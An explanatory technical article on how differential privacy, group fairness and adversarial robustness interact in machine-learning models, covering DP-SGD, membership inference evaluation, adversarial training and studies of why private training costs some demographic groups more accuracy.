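# How differential privacy, group fairness and adversarial robustness affect one another in trained models

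## What do privacy, fairness and robustness mean here, and how are they measured?

Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any single record in its training data. Group fairness means that a model treats demographic groups alike, by some stated measure. Adversarial robustness means that a model keeps its answer when someone makes a small, deliberate change to the input. Researchers have mostly studied these three properties separately, with different definitions and tests. But the usual methods for achieving them all change how a model learns, and a method meant for one property often affects another. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, reviewed these effects among the three properties and two more (explainability and uncertainty estimates) and found documented harm in both directions for every pair. Cresswell looked only for harms, so the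 review doesn't show how common they are.

Most of the experiments concern classifiers, which map an input x, such as a photograph or a loan application, to a label y. A classifier's behaviour depends on its parameters θ, a long list of numbers. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss ℓ(θ, x, y), which is high when the model gives the right label a low probability. The standard training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step takes a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. This step is repeated many thousands of times.

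### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

Suppose someone trains a model on a dataset D, and then again on D′, which has one record more or one record fewer. Training is random, so each dataset yields a whole distribution of possible models. Differential privacy (DP) caps the difference between those two distributions. In the version that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outcomes,

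Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The privacy budget is ε, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With δ = 0, one person's presence in the data can make an outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 times at ε = 8. δ is an allowance for failure. It has to be well below one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published one record at random would satisfy the inequality with δ at about that level.

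*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) points out that differential privacy is a property of the procedure, not the dataset. Except in trivial cases, a procedure must include randomness to satisfy the definition. Once the guarantee holds, nothing anyone later does with the finished model can weaken it.

Abadi and colleagues also gave the field its standard way of training such a model, DP-SGD. One step goes like this:

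1. Draw a random batch, taking each of the N training examples with probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by replacing gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size B to get a noisy average.
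6. Move the parameters against that average, by a distance that the learning rate η sets.

In one line:

θ ← θ − (η/B) · [Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise].

If C = 1 and three examples have gradients of lengths 0.5, 1 and 4, clipping leaves the first two unchanged and shrinks the third to a quarter of its length. Examples with the longest gradients are clipped the most, which matters for groups whose data is hard for a model to learn. Removing any one example then changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most 1, and noise on that scale can hide the change. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, notes that each example's gradient is clipped before averaging. Ordinary deep learning often uses clipping too, but usually after averaging, which does not limit any one example's contribution.

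A low clipping bound C distorts the direction of the average gradient, but raising C increases the noise, which scales with it. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

Every training step uses the data again and uses up some of the privacy budget. The total ε grows roughly with q√T, where T is the number of steps. In Abadi and colleagues' example (q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵), ε is 1.26 after 100 passes over the data and 2.55 after 400, so four times the training roughly doubles ε. An older accounting method gives 9.34 and 24.22 for the same two runs. A reported ε is therefore an upper bound that depends partly on how tight the analysis is.

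Training with differential privacy lowers accuracy. On MNIST (handwritten digits), the same paper reports 90%, 95% and 97% accuracy at ε = 0.5, 2 and 8, against 98.3% without privacy. On CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), accuracy was 67%, 70% and 73% at ε = 2, 4 and 8, against about 80% without privacy. Later techniques improved these figures considerably, but the trade-off remains.

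The code may also not do what the proof assumes. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines the division in step 5. Dividing by a constant chosen without reference to the data is harmless, but many implementations divide by the actual batch size, or by an expected size that depends on N. One extra record then changes the divisor, and with it the scale of the noise in every coordinate. Because a model has so many coordinates, an attacker has many chances to detect the change. Wang and colleagues audited single steps of four published methods on small datasets, and measured more leakage in all four than the standard analysis allows. How much this matters for a full-sized training run is less clear, because such audits take too much computation at that scale.

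### Membership inference, and how to score it

The definition of differential privacy concerns what a model could leak, so researchers usually attack a given model to find out what it does leak. In membership inference, the attacker has an example and tries to decide whether it was in the training data. This can be a serious breach in itself. If the training data came from patients with one disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

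In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) describe membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training example or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker, who can query the model, guesses which it is. The simplest attack guesses "member" whenever the model's loss on the example is low, since training lowers the loss on those examples. Carlini and colleagues built a much stronger attack, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). The attacker trains many "shadow" models, some with the example and some without, fits a bell curve to each group's scores on the example, and checks which curve makes the real model's score more likely.

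Early work scored attacks by average accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members, where guessing gets 50%. Carlini and colleagues argue that this average hides whether an attack can reliably identify anyone. An attack that identifies 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random on the rest has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about every user, but only the first reliably exposes anyone. On their CIFAR-10 model, the simple loss attack had 60% accuracy overall, but it was right only 48% of the time among the 1% of examples it marked most confidently as members.

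They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack catches) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly accuses), say 0.1%. Many later papers adopted this score, but it is still an average over the dataset. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure the rates for each image separately. Across the dataset, the attack caught 4% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed image. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as a boat on land. This matters for judging whether privacy risk falls unevenly on people, because a low average is compatible with near-certain exposure for a few.

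Attack scores can also be too high. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that drawing all the shadow models' training sets from one fixed pool makes the models look more alike than they should. When each set is half the pool, as is common, the estimated variance can be about half its true value, which makes members look easier to tell from non-members than they are. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) found that standard measures against overfitting weaken LiRA considerably, and that the set of examples it flags at very low false-positive rates changes a lot from one training run to the next. It also criticises the equal mix of members and non-members. At the 4% true-positive rate and 0.1% false-positive rate above, about 98% of the attacker's accusations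 are correct if half the candidates are members, but fewer than 30% are correct if one in a hundred is.

A measured attack rate depends heavily on the set-up, and a low rate is weak evidence of safety because, as Cresswell says, a stronger attack could always exist. Aerni and colleagues tested five defences without formal guarantees, using attacks adapted to each defence and aimed at the most vulnerable examples. They found leakage an order of magnitude higher than the usual evaluations had indicated.

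A DP guarantee works from the other side. It implies that for any attack, on any example in any dataset,

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

At ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can correctly identify a member of the training set more than about 0.27% of the time (plus δ). The failure of particular attacks cannot establish such a limit. But the bound is useful only when ε is small. At ε = 8, an attack with the same false-positive rate could succeed 99.97% of the time without violating the guarantee. A model without a useful bound may still resist attacks well. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for high accuracy, gave up on any meaningful ε, and found that it protected the data better than all five of the other defences. When a paper reports that a method "raises privacy risk", it is therefore worth checking whether this refers to a weaker bound or a more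 successful attack.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly in order to make a model err. To pin down "slightly", fix a radius r and allow any x′ within that distance of the original x. For images, the usual distance lets every pixel change by at most r. (Papers often call this radius ε as well. It has nothing to do with the privacy budget.) The attacker wants the allowed input with the highest loss:

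maximise ℓ(θ, x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

No one can solve this exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters. PGD leaves the parameters alone and uses the gradient with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which to nudge each pixel to raise the loss. The attacker starts at a point near x and repeats

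x′ ← Π[x′ + α · sign(∇ℓ(θ, x′, y))],

where α is a small step size and Π moves the result back inside the permitted region if it has strayed out.

Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [the maximum of ℓ(θ, x′, y) over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r].

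In practice, the developer runs PGD on each training example and takes an ordinary gradient step on the altered version instead of the original. The model learns to classify the worst nearby input correctly. Against the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried, their networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack is called robust accuracy, as opposed to clean accuracy, which is measured on unaltered inputs.

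If the inner maximum were computed exactly, a low training loss would prove that no permitted change fools the model on those examples. But PGD only finds a high point, which may not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random positions around each of five images and found the final losses tightly bunched with no outliers. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that attacks of the same kind will not do much better. Robust accuracy, like a failed membership attack, therefore leaves open whether a stronger attack would succeed, and it means little unless reported with the attack and the radius.

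"Robustness" can also refer to corrupted training data, which causes confusion. A training procedure is robust in this sense if a few bad or malicious records do not change the model much. Differential privacy helps with this almost by definition, and Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal use the word this way when they write that private training improves robustness. Adversarial robustness concerns how a finished model responds to an altered input. The DP inequality compares models trained on neighbouring datasets and does not limit how steeply one model's loss rises around a given input, so a model could satisfy it and still be very easy to fool.

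### Three measures of group fairness

Write G for a person's group, Y for the true outcome and Ŷ for the model's decision, with 1 as the favourable value. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, discuss two of the most common measures. Demographic parity holds when every group gets the favourable decision equally often:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 2).

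Equalised odds holds when the groups match among people with the same true outcome:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 2, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Equalized odds requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates across groups. A simpler measure is the accuracy gap, the difference in clean accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups.

These can come apart completely. Here is an invented lender that assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups:

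| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay, and get the loan | 30 | 12 |
| Would default, and get the loan | 5 | 8 |
| Acceptance rate | 35% | 20% |
| True-positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 84% |

The model is perfectly fair under equalised odds. Under demographic parity, it disadvantages group 2 by 15 percentage points, yet its accuracy is 9 points lower for group 1. These results differ because the groups repay at different rates, which each measure handles differently.

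Suppose the lender now equalizes acceptance rates by approving 15 of the rejected applicants in group 2 at random. This achieves demographic parity, but on average only one or two of those 15 would repay, so the false-positive rate in group 2 rises from 10% to about 27% and accuracy falls from 84% to about 72%. Hardt and colleagues make two complaints about demographic parity. The first is that it lets a lender choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as in this example, as long as the percentages match. The second is that it can rule out a perfect predictor. A lender who predicted repayment perfectly would accept 50 people from group 1 and 20 from group 2, which violates parity. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes parity as a stronger form of the US "four-fifths rule", under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest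 group's; in the table, the ratio is 57%.

The same paper expresses both parity and equalised odds as equations that a learning algorithm must satisfy while it minimises error. These constraints change what the model learns, whereas Hardt and colleagues proposed leaving the model as it is and adjusting its decisions after training. A finding about one kind of intervention may not apply to the other, and the choice of measure matters just as much. Cresswell, for example, describes the harm that private training does to fairness in terms of the accuracy gap, which could widen even if a lender satisfied equalised odds.

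Much of what research on adversarial training calls unfairness involves no groups of people. The experiments often use datasets like CIFAR-10 and find that a model is less robust on some classes than others, such as cats than cars. A class is the label the model is trained to predict, whereas a group is defined by a fact about people and may cut across all the classes. Equalised odds compares groups within each class, while a class-wise gap compares the classes themselves and can be computed without knowing anyone's group. Cresswell lists class-wise gaps under fairness, which is understandable because the formula for the accuracy gap is the same for classes as for groups, and in both cases a good average hides poor performance on part of the data. A class-wise gap becomes a gap between groups when class and group are correlated, as they would be if a diagnostic model did badly on a disease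 that mostly affects one population. That correlation depends on the dataset, so it can't be inferred from results on CIFAR-10.

### Side effects and combined methods

Most of the evidence comes from studies that apply a method designed for one property and measure its effect on another. For instance, researchers train one model normally and another with DP-SGD, then compare the accuracy gaps between groups in the two models. Any difference is a side effect of private training. Other studies combine two or more methods, such as DP-SGD and a fairness constraint, to test whether one model can have all the intended properties.

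The side effects of each method alone don't reliably predict the outcome of combining them. Suppose the accuracy gap is 5 points with ordinary training, 9 with private training and 3 with a fairness constraint. If the two changes simply added up, using both methods would give a gap of 7. The actual gap could be 3 if the constraint corrects the effect of clipping, or 12 if the noise makes the constraint ineffective. Researchers can't separate the methods' effects from the combined model alone, so they need four models: one with neither method, one with each, and one with both. Three methods require eight models, and combining all three may have an effect that doesn't appear in any pair.

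Methods can also conflict directly, apart from their side effects, as in Cresswell's example of private adversarial training. Adversarial training may create several altered copies of each example, while the privacy proof for DP-SGD relies on each person contributing one gradient of length at most C. If a developer clips the copies separately, someone with five copies in the batch can move the sum by 5C, and noise calibrated to C no longer hides their contribution. Averaging the copies' gradients before clipping restores the bound but takes considerable computing time and memory.

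## Why does private training cost some groups more accuracy?

Private training reduces a model's accuracy more for some groups than for others. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) was the first paper to show this for DP-SGD, by comparing models trained with and without privacy on several tasks. Small groups usually lost more accuracy than large ones, and groups for which the non-private model was already less accurate tended to lose the most. Later experiments confirmed that the losses are unequal, but in some cases the larger group or the group with higher initial accuracy lost more, so group size alone can't explain the difference.

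### Faces, tweets, species and Reddit posts

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to tell men from women in photographs, using 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones and aiming for ε below 10. Private training reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. This evidence is fairly weak, because the 5,000 test faces had the same proportions, so only about 83 were darker-skinned. The darker-skinned faces also came from a different photo collection, which may have differed in other ways. A companion experiment on guessing age used 60,000 faces and 72 subgroups, defined by age, gender and skin colour. The private model tended to do worse on the smaller subgroups, and the subgroups with the lowest accuracy under non-private training lost the most.

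In the tweet experiment, the models classified sentiment as positive or negative. The dataset contained 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. All the models learned the standard tweets almost perfectly, but the two private models (ε = 3.87 and 8.99) did much worse than the non-private one on the African-American tweets. The task was partly artificial. Private training on the raw text still lagged after two days, so the researchers added an emoji to about 90% of the tweets to signal both sentiment and dialect. A model could score well by learning only these emojis, and the ones for African-American English appeared in only about 900 tweets.

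The species experiment used 60,000 nature photographs in eight classes, from 20,574 birds down to 1,119 ray-finned fish. At ε = 4.67, the private model nearly matched the ordinary one on the large classes and did significantly worse on the small ones. But both models classified reptiles well, although reptiles were fairly rare in the data.

The Reddit experiment used federated learning, in which many users train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the changes. In this setting, private training clips each user's whole update instead of each example's gradient. The model predicted the next word in posts by 80,000 users, with a weaker privacy guarantee than in the other experiments (ε above 10). Overall accuracy was about 18% with or without privacy. But the private model did worse than the non-private model for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about equally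 well for those with larger vocabularies, and much better for those with very small ones. The private model tended to guess the most common words, and users with very small vocabularies mostly posted emojis and special symbols. The researchers had replaced these with a single placeholder, so the next "word" was easy to guess. Private training can therefore help a group whose data is simple enough.

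### Clipping alone, noise alone, and both

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov present the face, tweet and species results as charts. Their exact figures come from a smaller experiment on MNIST, the handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of most other digits. They chose 8 because the ordinary model missed it most often, confusing it with 3 and 9. Then they trained one model with neither part of DP-SGD, one with each part, and one with both (ε = 6.23):

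| Training | Accuracy on 8s |
|---|---|
| No clipping, no noise | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise | 77% |

If the two losses added up, the private model would get 89% of the 8s right. It does far worse, so most of the drop in accuracy comes from the combination. Accuracy on 2s, a well-represented digit, fell only from 99% to 98%.

Changing the other settings did not close the accuracy gap between 2s and 8s. At every noise level that kept ε under 10, the gap was at least 20 percentage points, compared with under 3 without privacy. Larger batches narrowed the gap but raised ε. Longer training used up the privacy budget without closing the gap. When the researchers left only 50 examples of the digit 8 in the data, the private model could not learn the digit at all within their limit on ε.

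### How the loss arises

An example has a long gradient when a small change to the model's parameters would reduce its loss a lot, which is usually the case when the model gets the example badly wrong. Because the training set has only 500 images of the digit 8, a random batch of 256 images contains two or three 8s and about 28 each of most other digits. The early steps therefore mostly improve the model on the other digits, so their gradients shrink while those of the 8s stay long.

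In ordinary training this imbalance corrects itself. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the average gradient length was initially 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the well-represented digits. The long gradients gave the few 8s a large influence on each step, so the model learned them, and after ten passes over the data the average lengths for all digits were below 1.

Clipping weakens this correction. For example, a batch of 100 might contain 90 majority-group examples with gradients of length 0.5 and 10 minority-group examples with gradients of length 4. If the gradients within each group point the same way, their lengths add up, so the majority contributes 90 × 0.5 = 45 and the minority contributes 10 × 4 = 40, or 47% of the total. Clipping at C = 1 leaves the majority's gradients unchanged but shortens each minority gradient to length 1, so the minority's contribution falls to 10, or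 18% of the new total.

The added noise then affects the minority more, because clipping has left it with a smaller contribution. In the MNIST experiment, C was 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction. The two or three 8s in a batch could contribute a combined gradient of length at most 2 or 3, while the other digits could contribute up to about 250. These figures fit Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's explanation of their four results. With noise alone, the 8s' gradients are long enough to outweigh it. With clipping alone, even a shortened gradient moves the model slightly in the right direction at each step, and over thousands of steps the model learns most of the 8s. With both, the noise drowns out much of what remains of the 8s' gradients after clipping.

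The model then makes little progress on the 8s, which made up 0.9% of the data. Under full DP-SGD, their average gradient reached a length of 170 and was still 110 after 60 passes over the data. For the well-represented digits, the average length fell from 23 to 11. If most gradients are that much longer than C, clipping shortens nearly all of them to a length of 1, so a group's influence depends on little more than its number of examples.

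*Neither Private Nor Fair* (Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern in models trained to detect smiles in photographs of celebrities. The accuracy gap between women (the majority) and men stayed roughly constant in ordinary training but kept growing in private training. This is what one would expect if each private training step mainly improved the model on the majority, so that the minority's gradients were clipped again at the next step.

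### Separating the two losses

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, derived formulas for how much a single private step raises a group's loss, compared with an ordinary step. For a group a, the main parts are roughly

loss from clipping ≈ η · ⟨g_a, g − ḡ⟩

loss from noise ≈ ½ · η² · v · Tr(H_a).

Here η is the learning rate, g_a is the group's average gradient, g is the average gradient over all the data, and ḡ is the average of the clipped gradients. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two long vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. The variance of the noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient is v. H_a is the Hessian of the group's loss, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change. Its trace, Tr(H_a),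 is the sum of the curvature over all the parameters. The clipping loss also has a curvature term, but Tran and colleagues found that it rarely mattered much.

To apply the clipping formula to the batch of 100, suppose the majority's gradients lie along the first axis and the minority's along the second. The average gradient is (0.45, 0.40) before clipping and (0.45, 0.10) after, so clipping removes (0, 0.30). The minority's average gradient is (0, 4), which gives a loss of 4 × 0.30 × η = 1.2η. The majority's is (0.5, 0), which gives a loss of zero. Clipping hurts a group when the group's own gradients are long and clipping removes the part of the step that would have helped it.

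The noise added in private training moves the parameters in a random direction. If a group's loss changes in a straight line, the noise is as likely to lower it as to raise it. If the loss curves upwards, the increases outweigh the decreases, so the group's loss rises on average, and it rises more when the curve is sharper. In a simple linear classifier, the curve is sharper for examples with large input values and for those close to the decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to another. The factor for closeness is 0.5 when the model gives an example 50–50 odds, but only about 0.02 at 99–1. Noise mostly harms groups with many borderline cases, since a small change to the model can change the labels it gives them.

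Noise can cause unequal losses even without clipping. Tran and colleagues tested this with a different private method, which trains a simple model normally and then adds noise once to the finished parameters. Over 100 runs, groups with sharper curvature tended to lose more, and the relationship was stronger at stricter privacy budgets. In DP-SGD, clipping causes more of the loss than noise does when C is low, and less when C is high.

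In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, Xu, Du and Wu (2020) show one way in which group size matters, even though it does not appear in the noise formula. They examine how far clipping and noise shift each group's average gradient in a batch. The error from clipping is the average length cut off the group's gradients, which in the invented batch is 3 for the minority and 0 for the majority. The error from noise is proportional to the clipping threshold C divided by the number of examples in the group, so it is nine times as large for the minority, with ten examples, as for the majority, with ninety.

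### Why direction matters more than length

Clipping shortens the batch's combined gradient and usually also changes its direction. Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* that this change in direction, which they call gradient misalignment, is the main cause of unequal losses between groups.

In the invented batch where the two groups' gradients are at right angles, clipping changes the combined gradient from (45, 40) to (45, 10). Its length falls from 60 to 46, and it turns 29 degrees towards the majority's direction. Changing the learning rate can't undo the turn, because it only scales the step's length. Raising the rate by 31% would restore the original length, but the step would be about (59, 13), giving the majority more influence than it had before clipping and the minority only a third of what it had.

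A training step that is too short still lowers the overall loss, only more slowly, while a step whose direction has changed moves the model toward different parameters. Clipping also tends to shorten the same groups' gradients at every step, so its errors accumulate over training, whereas random noise points in a different direction each time and tends to cancel out.

Esipova and colleagues tested clipping's effects on the gradient's length and direction separately, training without noise on a version of MNIST with few 8s. A model that took steps in the original direction but with the clipped length got 99.0% of 2s and 93.5% of 8s right. A model that took steps in the clipped direction but with the original length got 96.8% of 2s and 84.1% of 8s right. Changing the direction lowered accuracy more than changing the length did on both digits, especially on the rarer 8s.

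According to their analysis, long gradients do little to make clipping unfair if the combined gradient keeps its direction. If its direction changes, a group with longer gradients loses more. Tran and colleagues had used gradient lengths alone to give a condition for when clipping harms one group more than another. On Adult, a standard set of US census records, that condition failed to detect the extra harm at any step, while a condition that includes the angles tracked it closely.

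There is a good argument that errors of direction explain the disparity, but noise still matters. Esipova and colleagues acknowledge that errors of direction can't be fully separated from errors of length, and that the errors at individual steps don't simply add up to the final loss. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment, accuracy on the 8s fell from 93% with clipping alone to 77% when noise was added. Even if noise favours no group on average, it may do the most damage to the group whose contribution clipping has already reduced.

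### When the larger or better-served group loses more

Xu and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with 500 images of the digit 8 and found a much larger gap between digits. Privacy lowered accuracy by 0.07 on 2s and by 0.68 on 8s, compared with 0.01 and 0.20 in the original. The data, network size and privacy budget were nearly the same, but their learning rate was 0.01 instead of 0.05. That may explain much of the difference, since clipping already shortens the training steps and a lower learning rate shortens them further. The size of the effect therefore depends on the training settings. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) cites a finding that the effect need not appear when those settings are chosen specifically for private training.

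Xu and colleagues then compared men and women in Adult and in a set of Dutch census records. The table shows their results beside those of Esipova and colleagues, who used a version of Adult with equal numbers of men and women and also trained a model to classify celebrity photographs by gender.

| Experiment | Group | Records | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy with privacy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
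| MNIST, ε = 6.55 (Xu and colleagues) | 8s | 500 | 92.9% | 24.8% | 68 |
| | 2s | 5,958 | 99.0% | 92.0% | 7 |
| Adult, ε = 3.1 (Xu and colleagues) | Men | 30,527 | 76.1% | 68.7% | 7 |
| | Women | 14,695 | 91.2% | 88.4% | 3 |
| Dutch census, ε = 2.66 (Xu and colleagues) | Men | 30,273 | 80.1% | 64.8% | 15 |
| | Women | 30,147 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 5 |
| Balanced Adult, ε = 3.41 (Esipova and colleagues) | Men | about 14,000 | 80.5% | 69.9% | 11 |
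| | Women | about 14,000 | 92.2% | 88.5% | 4 |
| Celebrity photographs, ε = 2.49 (Esipova and colleagues) | With glasses | about 13,000 | 89.7% | 74.0% | 16 |
| | Without glasses | about 189,000 | 95.8% | 86.5% | 9 |

The 8s and the people with glasses fit the original pattern. Each was the smaller group, had lower accuracy beforehand, and lost more. On the Adult dataset, men also had lower accuracy beforehand and lost more, but they outnumbered women two to one. They still lost more when Esipova and colleagues made the groups equal in size, so size can't explain the difference.

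The Dutch results go against both parts of the pattern. The groups were almost the same size, and the model was more accurate for men before private training, yet men lost about three times as much accuracy as women. They went from 3 points ahead of women to 8 points behind. However, this result depends on how researchers prepare the data. In Esipova and colleagues' version of the Dutch records, where the model predicts whether someone has a high-level occupation, men were already 7 points behind before private training. They again lost more accuracy, 4 points compared with less than 1 for women.

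In Xu and colleagues' results on MNIST, Adult and Dutch, the group with the longer average gradients lost more accuracy. Explaining the loss by gradient length is partly circular, because a group that the model fails to learn will keep long gradients, whatever caused the failure. Lengths measured early in training, or in training without clipping or noise, are better evidence. The MNIST 8s provide such evidence, since their gradients were already about four times as long as those of other digits at the start of training without clipping or noise.

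Stricter privacy doesn't always widen the accuracy gap between groups. Farrand and colleagues varied the share of men in 30,000 celebrity photographs from 30% down to 0.1%, and trained with ε at 16.2, 4.98 and 1.15. Even with 30% men, privacy widened the gap by about 5 points at the two looser budgets. With only 30 men in the data, the gap reached 19 points at ε = 16.2 and 52 at ε = 4.98. At every other share of men, the strictest budget, ε = 1.15, gave the gap closest to the one without privacy. The gap was small because the model had become much worse for everyone, with overall accuracy falling from 92% to 71% when 10% of the photographs were of men.

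### Which groups should expect to lose more?

A group's size helps predict whether it will lose more accuracy, but not reliably. A small group contributes less to each batch, so noise affects it more, and the model learns it later, so clipping is more likely to shorten its gradients. But the men in the Adult data lost more accuracy despite being the majority, and Tran and colleagues concluded from their own experiments that relative size "may not play a prime role". Low accuracy before private training is also only a rough guide, as the Dutch data show.

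How hard a group is to classify explains more of the cases. The 8s in the MNIST experiments were rare, but they were also hard to classify because they look like 3s and 9s. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) lists minorities and "confusable" groups, whose features resemble those of other groups, as the ones that private training tends to harm.

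In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ranked the test images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 by how much each one added to the variation within its class. Accuracy was nearly the same for typical and atypical images without privacy, but much lower for atypical ones with DP-SGD at ε = 8. They also built an artificial dataset with five classes of exactly 100 training examples each. Private models did almost perfectly when the feature shared by a class was strong. When it was weak, an ordinary model could still do well by memorising details of individual examples, but a private model could not. Atypical examples are not a demographic group, but a group with a larger share of them would lose more accuracy, whatever its size.

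The scale of the data also affects how much accuracy a group loses. In a linear classifier, an example's gradient is proportional to the size of its input values, so a group with larger recorded values can have longer gradients simply because of how the data was encoded. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) also identifies feature size as a source of unequal loss, along with clipping and imbalance.

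The best single predictor of a group's accuracy loss is therefore whether its gradients are long compared with the clipping threshold C and point in a different direction from other groups' gradients. Small group size, hard examples and large input values can all make gradients long, which is why each predicts accuracy loss in some datasets but not in others. A group with many examples near the decision boundary is also at risk from the added noise, even if clipping barely affects it.

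Differential privacy does not require all of this loss. Applying the DP inequality once for each record shows that, ignoring δ, k records can together change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^(kε). At ε = 1, the factor is only 7.4 for two records, so a model can't rely heavily on one or two unusual examples. For 500 records the factor is e^500, which is too large to be a meaningful limit, so this bound doesn't explain why a model should fail on a digit with 500 examples. Much of that failure comes from the way DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise, and a different training procedure might avoid it.

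## Can tuning, pre-training or correction remove the unequal cost of privacy?

Early studies of private training usually took a model that worked well without privacy, added clipping and noise to its training, and measured how much worse it performed. Most kept the old hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, batch size and number of layers. The best settings for private training are often different, so some of the unequal drop in performance in these studies may have come from poor settings. If so, a developer could avoid that part by tuning: trying many settings with DP-SGD switched on and keeping the best.

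### Tuning the settings for private training

Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, tested this idea on five datasets of personal records: Adult, two newer US census surveys (one for predicting income and one for employment), a law school dataset (LSAC) for predicting who passes the bar exam, and COMPAS, criminal records for predicting re-arrest. They trained three neural networks on each dataset. They trained the first without privacy, using the best settings they could find, and the second with DP-SGD and the same settings. For the third, they searched again for the settings that gave the highest AUC under DP-SGD, without considering fairness.

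AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The groups were all the combinations of sex and race in the data, and the gap is the highest group AUC minus the lowest.

| Dataset | AUC, no privacy | AUC, private, reused settings | AUC, private, tuned | Gap, no privacy | Gap, private, reused settings | Gap, private, tuned |
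|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Census income | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Census employment | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| LSAC | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| COMPAS | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Tuning recovered most of the overall loss. The tuned private model also had a smaller AUC gap than the non-private one on three of the five datasets. It came closer to demographic parity on all five and closer to equalised odds on four. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues concluded that DP-SGD does not systematically worsen group differences.

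The gaps are noisy, though, because some groups are tiny. The Adult test data includes only 60 American Indian women, so the largest gap can depend on a handful of people. On Adult, the AUC gap was still wider with tuned private training than without privacy, but the difference was about as large as the variation between runs.

The search also used a lot of privacy budget. Each record appeared in four of the five training splits, at ε = 5 each time, which adds up to 20. The search procedure added 2 and the final model another 5, for a total of 27. At ε = 27, one person's data could make an outcome about 500 billion times as likely, so the formal guarantee means very little. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues call this a conservative estimate, and the true leakage is probably much lower. For a fair comparison, they trained the model with reused settings once, at ε = 27. It still did much worse,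 which is good evidence that the settings mattered.

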